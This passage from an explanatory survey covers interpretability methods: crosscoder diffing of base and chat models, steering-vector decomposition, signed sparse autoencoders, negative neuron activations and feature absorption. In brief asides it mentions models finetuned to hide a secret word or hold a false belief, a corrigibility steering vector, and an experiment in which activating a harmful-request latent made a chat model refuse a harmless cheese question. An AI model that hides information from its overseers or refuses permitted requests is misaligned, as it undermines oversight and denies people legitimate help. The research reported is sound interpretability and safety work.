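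If only the chat model uses a concept, there is nothing for d_base to reconstruct, so it should shrink to length zero. The researchers trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, then compared the two lengths for each latent. The latents fell into three clear groups. Most had decoder directions of similar length in both models, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to it. The researchers took these model-specific latents to be concepts that the model had learned or forgotten during finetuning. They described the results as preliminary and said they couldn't immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

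A concept that exists only in the chat model should give d_base a length of zero. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the L1 penalty could also produce a zero for a concept that both models use.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

The crosscoder's penalty for each latent is λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever its concept is present, and the concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. If s is the length of d_base and λ is 2, the base model's part of the loss is

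(0.9 − s)² + 2s

As in the one-latent problem, the best length for the base direction would be 0.9 − 1, which is negative, so training sets it to 0. The chat direction gets a length of 3 − 1 = 2. The latent now appears to belong only to the chat model, although the concept is 30% as strong in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's 0.9 remains in the reconstruction error.

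The crosscoder's penalty is more likely to remove the base part because it adds the two lengths. With strengths of 0.9 and 3, removing the base part lowers the sum by the full 0.9. An SAE trained on both activation vectors joined end to end would instead penalise the length of the joined direction, which is √(0.9² + 3²) = 3.13, and removing the base part would shorten it by only 0.13.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it can uncover model-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint length doesn't produce exclusive latents. The clear separation into three groups therefore depends on the form of the penalty, not just on the two models.

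In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction contains the concept, but other latents supply it. Suppose the base and chat models represent a concept in the same way, with decoder directions of length 1, and the latent's activation is 2. A single shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, leaving out the factor λ. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one that reconstructs the concept only in the chat model and one that does so only in the base model, for a penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both solutions give the same reconstruction and the same L1 loss, but in the second a researcher would find a latent with no base direction and conclude that the concept was new.

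Minder and colleagues expected BatchTopK to reduce both problems. It doesn't penalise the length of decoder directions, so a weak base direction can keep a nonzero length. It also limits the number of active latents, so using two where one would do leaves room for one fewer elsewhere.

### Testing whether a latent is new

To test the zeros, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model, f · d_chat, and find the multiple β that best reconstructs the base model's activations. For each token *i*, let fᵢ be the latent's activation and hᵢ the base model's activation vector. Then

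β_base = Σ fᵢ (d_chat · hᵢ) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. Suppose the latent fires with an activation of 1 on 100 tokens. If the base model represents the latent's concept at half strength on 60 of them and not at all on the other 40, β_base is 0.3. If the chat model represents it at full strength on all 100, β_chat is 1 and the ratio β_base/β_chat is 0.3. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models use it equally.

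To find out why a latent was wrongly classified, they calculate the ratio twice more:

- The error ratio uses what each model's reconstruction misses when the latent is left out. A high value suggests complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is still in the error.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions themselves. A high value suggests latent decoupling, because other latents have already reconstructed the concept in the base model.

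The latent in the complete shrinkage example has an error ratio of 0.9/3 = 0.3. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so they would reject this one.

Latent scaling can also miss a concept that the base model represents. Tokens on which the crosscoder's latent is inactive add nothing to either sum in the formula for β, so the test can't detect the concept if the base model represents it only on those tokens.

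### How many of the new concepts were real?

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. A latent counted as "chat-only" if its base direction was less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

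The researchers then repeated the comparison with other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if latent scaling gave it a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
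| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. The error ratios of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents in Gemma reached only about 0.5, below the cut-off, so the 2,132 false latents are mainly cases of decoupling. The count would exclude latents affected only by complete shrinkage, such as the one in the example.

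In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. Minder and colleagues also found signs of both problems in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same models.

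The error ratio was also higher for latents that fired more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This resembles the unexplained link between frequency and shrinkage in Pythia-70m. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

BatchTopK identified no new latents at all in the two rows where it has no false ones, so those rows are weaker evidence in its favour than they seem. In the medical comparison, 55 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had latent-scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 21 for L1. Those 55 may well represent something that medical training introduced or strengthened, but their base directions were too long for them to count as new. A researcher who looked only at decoder lengths would have concluded that the training added no concepts.

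### The patching test

Latent scaling measures how well a latent explains activations, but not whether it affects what the chat model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the base and chat models. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the hybrid's next-token predictions were from the chat model's. If the chosen latents carry what finetuning changed, adding them should lower the divergence.

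The researchers ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the relatively shortest base directions and tested the two halves of the ranking separately. On the first nine tokens of each response, excluding the very first, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half of the same ranking did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

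Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 78% in both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but the lengths of its decoder directions didn't show which latents captured it.

Some of the BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret, including one that activated on requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers artificially activated it on the question "How do I make cheese?", the chat model at first refused to give instructions, then offered some general information.

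About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations on those tokens alone, without using any latents, did as well in the test as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed. Even an accurate list of chat-only latents would therefore leave out much of what finetuning changed.

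Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the middle layers of small models and paid little attention to shared and base-only latents. They also can't tell whether a chat-only latent represents a concept that finetuning created or an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

### What BatchTopK crosscoders miss

Later work, including *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares models with different architectures, has adopted BatchTopK. But BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it beats a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

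This preference matters most when finetuning changes the model only a little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models finetuned to acquire one narrow behaviour, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They argue that ordinary crosscoders leave out the resulting changes in activations because these are too rare and too small to compete with shared concepts for the limited number of latents that can be active at once.

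Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models. It also adds a loss, which only those latents can reduce, for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Across ten finetuned models, the researchers used it to find latents that strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour when manipulated. It performed about as well as a method that compares activations directly without a learned dictionary.

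Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report that decoder lengths are almost never exactly zero in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically had Qwen directions about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

They therefore divided the dictionary before training into latents for the first model, latents for the second and shared latents, and forced the unused directions to be zero. On synthetic data, this design found more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, in which missing a concept is worse than checking a false positive.

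The design imposes these zeros, so they are not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested for that separately. They used a linear map, trained without the crosscoder, to translate a latent's direction into the other model's activation space. They then added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, and had a language model rate how similarly the two models behaved. Less similar behaviour was stronger evidence that the concept was exclusive to one model.

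## What is lost when negative values are set to zero?

The SAEs described so far output zero for every negative pre-activation. On "invoice", for example, the bridge latent had a pre-activation of −1.1 and an output of 0. Losing the −1.1 seems harmless, because an invoice isn't the opposite of a bridge. The value is probably interference, like the −0.81 that one concept in the pentagon adds to the measurement of a concept two corners away.

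Some negative values carry meaning. If a model stores pressure on a single line, a negative value could mean that the pressure is too low. When researchers compare two activation vectors, a negative value can also show that one contains less of a concept than the other. Setting the value to zero loses little if the dictionary has another latent pointing the opposite way, because that latent will fire instead. Otherwise, the information ends up in the reconstruction error or in an unrelated latent that points in roughly the right direction.

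### Decomposing a steering vector

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One way to make one is to collect pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour (the positive prompt) and one that doesn't (the negative prompt), and average the differences between their activation vectors:

v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

Researchers have run steering vectors through SAEs to find out which concepts they contain, with mixed results. Some active latents seemed unrelated to the steered behaviour, and the SAE's reconstruction often steered the model less well than the original vector. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why.

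They made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer at the end. One question was whether the model consented to being less helpful to free users from now on. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents.

Suppose a latent's activation averages 1 on the positive prompts and 5 on the negative ones. The steering vector then contains −4 times the latent's direction, so adding it to the model's activations should weaken the latent's concept. The SAE can't output −4, so it outputs 0, the same value it would output if the vector were unrelated to the concept.

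Of the latents that were active on the positive or negative prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. When Mayne and colleagues ran the steering vector through the SAE, these latents had an activation of 0.00.

A negative component can also produce a false positive. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector has a negative component along that latent's direction. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either set of prompts, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. If the steering vector contains −4 times the direction of 14004, its component along 3517 is −4 × −0.82 = 3.3. The SAE therefore gave latent 14004 an activation of 0 and latent 3517 a positive one. A researcher would conclude that the vector adds one concept, when the more natural reading is that it removes another.

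Mayne and colleagues note that both readings may be valid when the vector is considered on its own. Adding the vector reduces the direction of 14004 if the model's activations already contain it, and may activate 3517 if they don't. The vector's effect could therefore depend on the text the model is processing, a question they left for later research.

Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern for six behaviours besides corrigibility, including sycophancy and refusal. For each of the seven, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the positive and negative prompts, and 44 to 58 of them were more active on the negative prompts. A share of about half isn't surprising, since swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" would reverse every sign. Negative components are common by this count, but the researchers didn't test how much each one contributes to steering.

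### The encoder bias

Mayne and colleagues found a problem that would distort the results even if SAEs allowed negative activations. A steering vector has a much smaller norm than an ordinary activation vector, so the encoder's fixed biases can outweigh it. To show this, they gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts.

| Latent | Activation on the steering vector | Activation on the zero vector |
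|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four latents were among the five most active on both vectors. The steering vector itself accounts for only about 6 of latent 4888's activation of 95.

Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activation vectors contain some components that are nearly the same for every text, including a large negative one along latent 4888. The SAE learned a large positive bias that cancels it. Subtracting one activation vector from another to make a steering vector removes this shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Multiplying the difference by a constant doesn't bring the component back.

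Other researchers have kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the combination of latents that best fits the vector. This avoids the bias, but the search must still select either a negative amount of latent 14004 or a positive amount of latent 3517.

### Subtracting after encoding

The remedy that Mayne and colleagues propose is to run the SAE on each prompt's activations first, and subtract afterwards:

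average of (f(a₊) − f(a₋))

The SAE then processes only ordinary activation vectors, for which its biases are appropriate, and the differences can be negative. Latent 14004 would get a negative value, and latent 3517 would get a value near zero because it rarely fires on either kind of prompt.

The thresholds are useful here. Subtracting the pre-activations instead would cancel the biases but give the same result as measuring the steering vector along each encoder direction, and the false positive on 3517 would return.

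However, the method can't detect a change that stays below a latent's threshold. The thresholds in this SAE ranged from 1.12 to 9.86. If a latent with the highest threshold had a pre-activation of 9 on one prompt and 1 on the other, the difference would be 0. The method also encodes two vectors for every difference, so it has two sets of reconstruction errors. Mayne and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether a vector rebuilt from these differences steers the model as well as the original.

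### SAEs with signed latents

Another option is to let latents have negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, changed the TopK rule to keep the k pre-activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. If five latents have pre-activations of −2.5, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.6, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −2.5. A zero from AbsTopK is also more informative because it limits the pre-activation on both sides, in this case to between −2.5 and 2.5.

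In one example, Zhu and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman" and found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A non-negative SAE would need two latents to represent both.

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four small language models, and AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. A signed latent can add or subtract its decoder direction, which gives AbsTopK twice as many directions to use, so its lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the models' concepts come in opposites. They also varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand, which may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage.

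AbsTopK had a small advantage in steering too. On one layer of Qwen3 4B, it raised the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to about 75 with the other two. A steering vector made from labelled examples did about as well as AbsTopK on both tests.

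Wieciech and colleagues built a signed version of the gated SAE. Leaving out its scaling factors and offsets, its activation function is

Bi-Jump-ReLU(z) = z if z > δ⁺ or z < −δ⁻, and 0 otherwise

The range from −δ⁻ to δ⁺ is called the dead zone. If a latent's dead zone runs from −1 to 1, a pre-activation of 0.6 becomes 0. A pre-activation of −1.1 stays −1.1, so the SAE subtracts 1.1 times the decoder direction.

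If one signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, a dictionary should need only half as many latents. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to a gated SAE with 32,768, at three places in each of two models. With 64 latents active on average, the signed SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the gated SAE. Its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower.

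The signed SAE reconstructed the outputs of both models' MLP blocks (the parts that contain the neurons) better than a gated SAE of the same size, but it was about equal or slightly worse elsewhere.

Larger signed SAEs were sometimes unstable. At one place in SmolLM3-3B, the full-width version's reconstructions sometimes became worse than outputting the average activation vector. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this.

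### One latent with two meanings

A signed latent is harder to interpret when its concept has no opposite. In the toy model from the gated SAE paper, interference has a standard deviation of 1, so 16% of the inputs without the concept exceed a threshold of 1. Another 16% would fall below a second threshold at −1, and their negative activations would reflect only interference.

Training can also give the two sides of a signed latent unrelated meanings. In Pythia-1B, Wieciech and colleagues found a latent that has one sign on the phrase "Parent Revolution" and the other on tokens for media owned by Murdoch. In the blinded audit, nameable opposites were rare in signed latents and also in pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions. Yet between 4% and 77% of the signed latents fired often enough on both sides to measure each side separately, depending on the model and on the SAE's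 location and size. Most of this two-sided use therefore seems to save space in the dictionary rather than represent opposites.

The negative sides still affect the model's behaviour. Wieciech and colleagues could push that behaviour in either direction by intervening on a single signed latent. Pairs of opposite-looking latents from ordinary SAEs didn't work this way. A researcher using signed latents therefore needs a description of each side, and can't assume that one is the negation of the other.

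### Negative activations in neurons

The activation functions of a model's own neurons affect its computation, unlike an SAE's zeros. Older models often used ReLU, while more recent ones mostly use GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
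|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −5 | 0 | about 0 | −0.03 |

These negative outputs are small, and SiLU never goes below about −0.28. But most current language models combine the function with a second measurement that can make a neuron strongly negative. In SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely used design of this kind, a neuron computes

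activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The first factor is the gate, which largely determines whether the neuron fires. The second can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, w_out, and adds the result to the model's activation vector.

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds a lot of w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts a lot of w_out |
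| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little |

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change what a gated neuron does. But the reversal turns every positive activation negative. The choice of which side is positive is therefore arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the positive side to be the important one.

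*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. A researcher who set negative activations to zero would miss this effect. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John" either.

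In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts the two sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting the poles separately makes sense for gated neurons, whose two poles respond to different inputs and have opposite effects. But the share of neurons with one job could be much lower than 90%. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

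The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Which neuron activations matter?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in a Qwen3.6 model had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a cut-off for neurons should remove both positive and negative values near zero, rather than all negative values.

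Models differ in the share of neurons they can do without. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai allowed each a 2.9% rise in loss and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep about 38% of its neurons on each token, and the largest about 22%.

Small negative values can matter too. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. In three models with SiLU gates, they set only the negative gate pre-activations of these neurons to zero, which changes each gate's output by at most 0.28. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer still doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5% was enough to double that of Qwen3 8B.

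With only 1% of neurons treated, the models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Kong and colleagues had to treat more than a third of Llama's most ordinary neurons to raise its perplexity by the same amount. That left its grammar largely intact but lowered its scores more on most tests of science knowledge and common sense.

The unusual neurons gave clearly different negative values to similar inputs, especially function words such as determiners and prepositions. Setting those values to zero removed the distinctions. Zeroing the negative values of randomly chosen neurons had much less effect, so the finding doesn't extend to negative pre-activations in general.

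## Why can a latent stay inactive when its concept is present?

One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE appears to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but stays at zero on "short", although Gemma 2 2B can identify that word's first letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe this latent in *A is for Absorption*. They call the failure absorption and attribute it to the pressure for sparsity during training. Another latent already fires on "short" and can also supply the S direction, so the SAE needs one fewer active latent if the S latent stays at zero.

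### When one concept implies another

Absorption can arise when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. In a toy model, let the orthogonal unit vectors s and w be the directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short". Ignoring all other directions, the activation vector is s on "sand" and s + w on "short".

An SAE with two latents and no biases can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in two ways:

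| | General latent's encoder | General latent's decoder | Specific latent's encoder | Specific latent's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | s | s | w | w |
| With absorption | s − w | s | w | s + w |

Without absorption, both latents fire on "short". With absorption, the general latent's pre-activation on "short" is (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so only the specific latent fires, and its decoder adds both s and w.

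Suppose the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Without absorption, the average number of active latents per input is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With absorption, the average is 0.25, which is one sixth lower, and reconstruction is no worse. But the general latent fires on only 80% of the inputs that contain its concept.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider encoders of the form s − δw, with the specific latent's decoder equal to w + δs. Reconstruction is perfect for any δ from 0 to 1. If p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the sum of the two activations averages

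p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

An L1 penalty on this sum therefore favours raising δ to 1. The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. If they must have length 1, the specific latent must have an activation of √2 to supply s + w, and the average rises from 0.25 to 0.27, still below 0.30.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair, and the other two latents were unaffected. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a larger version of the data also learned the absorbing solution, because leaving the general latent inactive lets another latent be active in its place.

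Absorption can also be partial. When the general concept's strength varied slightly, the specific latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of it, and the general latent sometimes fired weakly to make up the difference:

| General concept | Specific concept | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
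| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The first two rows contain the same amount of the general concept, but its latent is less than a quarter as active in the second row. The specific concept doesn't always have to imply the general one for this to happen, since a weaker form of the pattern appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

### The S latent and the word "short"

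Chanin and colleagues used first letters to look for absorption in language models because they could label every token for this concept. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a dense probe for each letter on the activation vectors for these words. For each probe, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

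They scored each latent by F1, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of a latent's activations that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The latents' scores varied widely between SAEs, and in no SAE did they score as well as the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

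The S latent, number 6510, had an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", did. Latent 1085's decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's is. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers checked that the model uses this contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time and measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then repeated the test on what remained of latent 1085's contribution after taking out the S direction. Removing this remainder had no significant effect, so the S direction was responsible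 for the drop.

Shi and colleagues point out that this experiment is evidence of absorption for one latent in one dictionary. Estimating how common absorption is requires an automatic test.

### Detecting absorption

A latent can also miss part of a concept because the concept is split cleanly between two latents. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Researchers call this feature splitting, and it does little harm if they know to use both latents.

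Chanin and colleagues therefore begin their test by finding all the main latents for a letter. They train a classifier on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and count each added latent as a main one if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Next, they find tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. Such a token counts as absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer when removed, and its decoder direction points at least slightly towards the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

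The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The toy model suggests that width matters because a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can create another gap in a general latent.

These rates are probably too low. The test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer. Removing a latent at the original word no longer changes that answer, even if absorption still occurs there.

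Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, replaced the removal step with a measurement along the probe's direction. Let M be the main latents' total contribution along this direction and A the contribution of other latents that point the same way. If the main latents supply less than the full amount in the model's activation vector, the token's score is

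A / (A + M)

Suppose the activation vector has a component of 10 along the S direction, with the main latents contributing 2 and other latents contributing 6. The absorption score for this token is 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75, whereas the original test would count no absorption because a main latent is active. The SAE's score is the average over tokens.

This version works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it may count too much. SAEBench's published settings include in A every other active latent with a positive contribution, however small its overlap with the probe, and some of these overlaps could be accidental. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter test for full absorption, which requires the main latents to be essentially zero and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the component. The paper also extends the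 test from first letters to families of related concepts.

In SAEBench's comparison of seven kinds of SAE, absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, each nested part of the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the smallest part contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, leaving the S latent inactive on "short" makes that part's reconstruction worse.

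Absorption may also explain why latents went to zero when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to "This is a shovel". But they argue that if absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs would have lost latents at a markedly different rate from other SAEs.

### Absorption and near misses

Printing the pre-activations or lowering θ would reveal the bridge latent's 0.6 on "harbour". It need not reveal an absorbed concept, because the encoder has subtracted the signal before the threshold applies. The toy model gives these pre-activations for the general latent:

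| Token | Strength of "starts with S" | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With absorption, no threshold can separate "short" from "dog". If the model represented the word "short" with strength 2, the pre-activation would be −1, below that for "dog", so lowering the threshold would make the latent activate on "dog" first. The activation vector still contains the concept, however. Measuring along the latent's decoder direction, which is still s, gives 1 on "short" and 0 on "dog", although a real model would add interference.

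A small change in wording can deactivate a latent whose score was only just above the cutoff. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They also recorded how far each active latent's score exceeded the cutoff. Among latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% went to zero on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

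The number of latents allowed to be active, k, mattered more than the size of the dictionary. For rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, the average share that stayed active was:

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Latents become less reliable when more of them are allowed to be active. Huang and colleagues explain that many latents then have scores close to the cutoff, so they can easily move in or out of the top k. At high k, the lowest scores in the top k are often negative, so the ReLU that follows sets them to zero. Raising k also makes latents fire more often in general, so the group of rarely firing latents at k = 128 may contain different kinds of latents from the group at k = 32, which complicates the comparison.

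It could be correct for some of these latents to turn off, because a paraphrase may remove a word or grammatical pattern that the latent tracks. But the link with the margin suggests a possible fix. Huang and colleagues added a training loss to keep latents that are active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they hadn't used to develop the method, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by 8.8 percentage points.

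Repeated tests can also help tell a near miss from absorption. After a near miss, the latent may activate when the same idea is worded differently. With absorption, the latent tends to stay inactive whenever the more specific concept is present, so testing more sentences containing "short" would mostly produce more zeros.

### Testing a latent on similar texts

A word's first letter is easy to label, but researchers have no labelled texts for most of the concepts in a large dictionary of latents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write texts for each concept. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, mostly the ones that activated it most strongly. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini without a description of the latent and asked for similar ones. They measured the latent's recall as the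 share of ten generated passages that activated it.

Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope SAE with about one million, 2,061 remained after filtering, and most of those had high recall. Among the remaining latents, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use a description of the latent to predict accurately which texts would activate it. But 82 of these (6%) had a recall of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had a recall of 0.2 or less.

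A latent can score well on interpretability and still be unreliable because the test includes few passages that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. SAEBench's version, which Tian and colleagues used, gives a language model four passages chosen because they activate the latent and ten chosen at random. Random passages seldom contain the concept, so the latent's misses barely lower its score.

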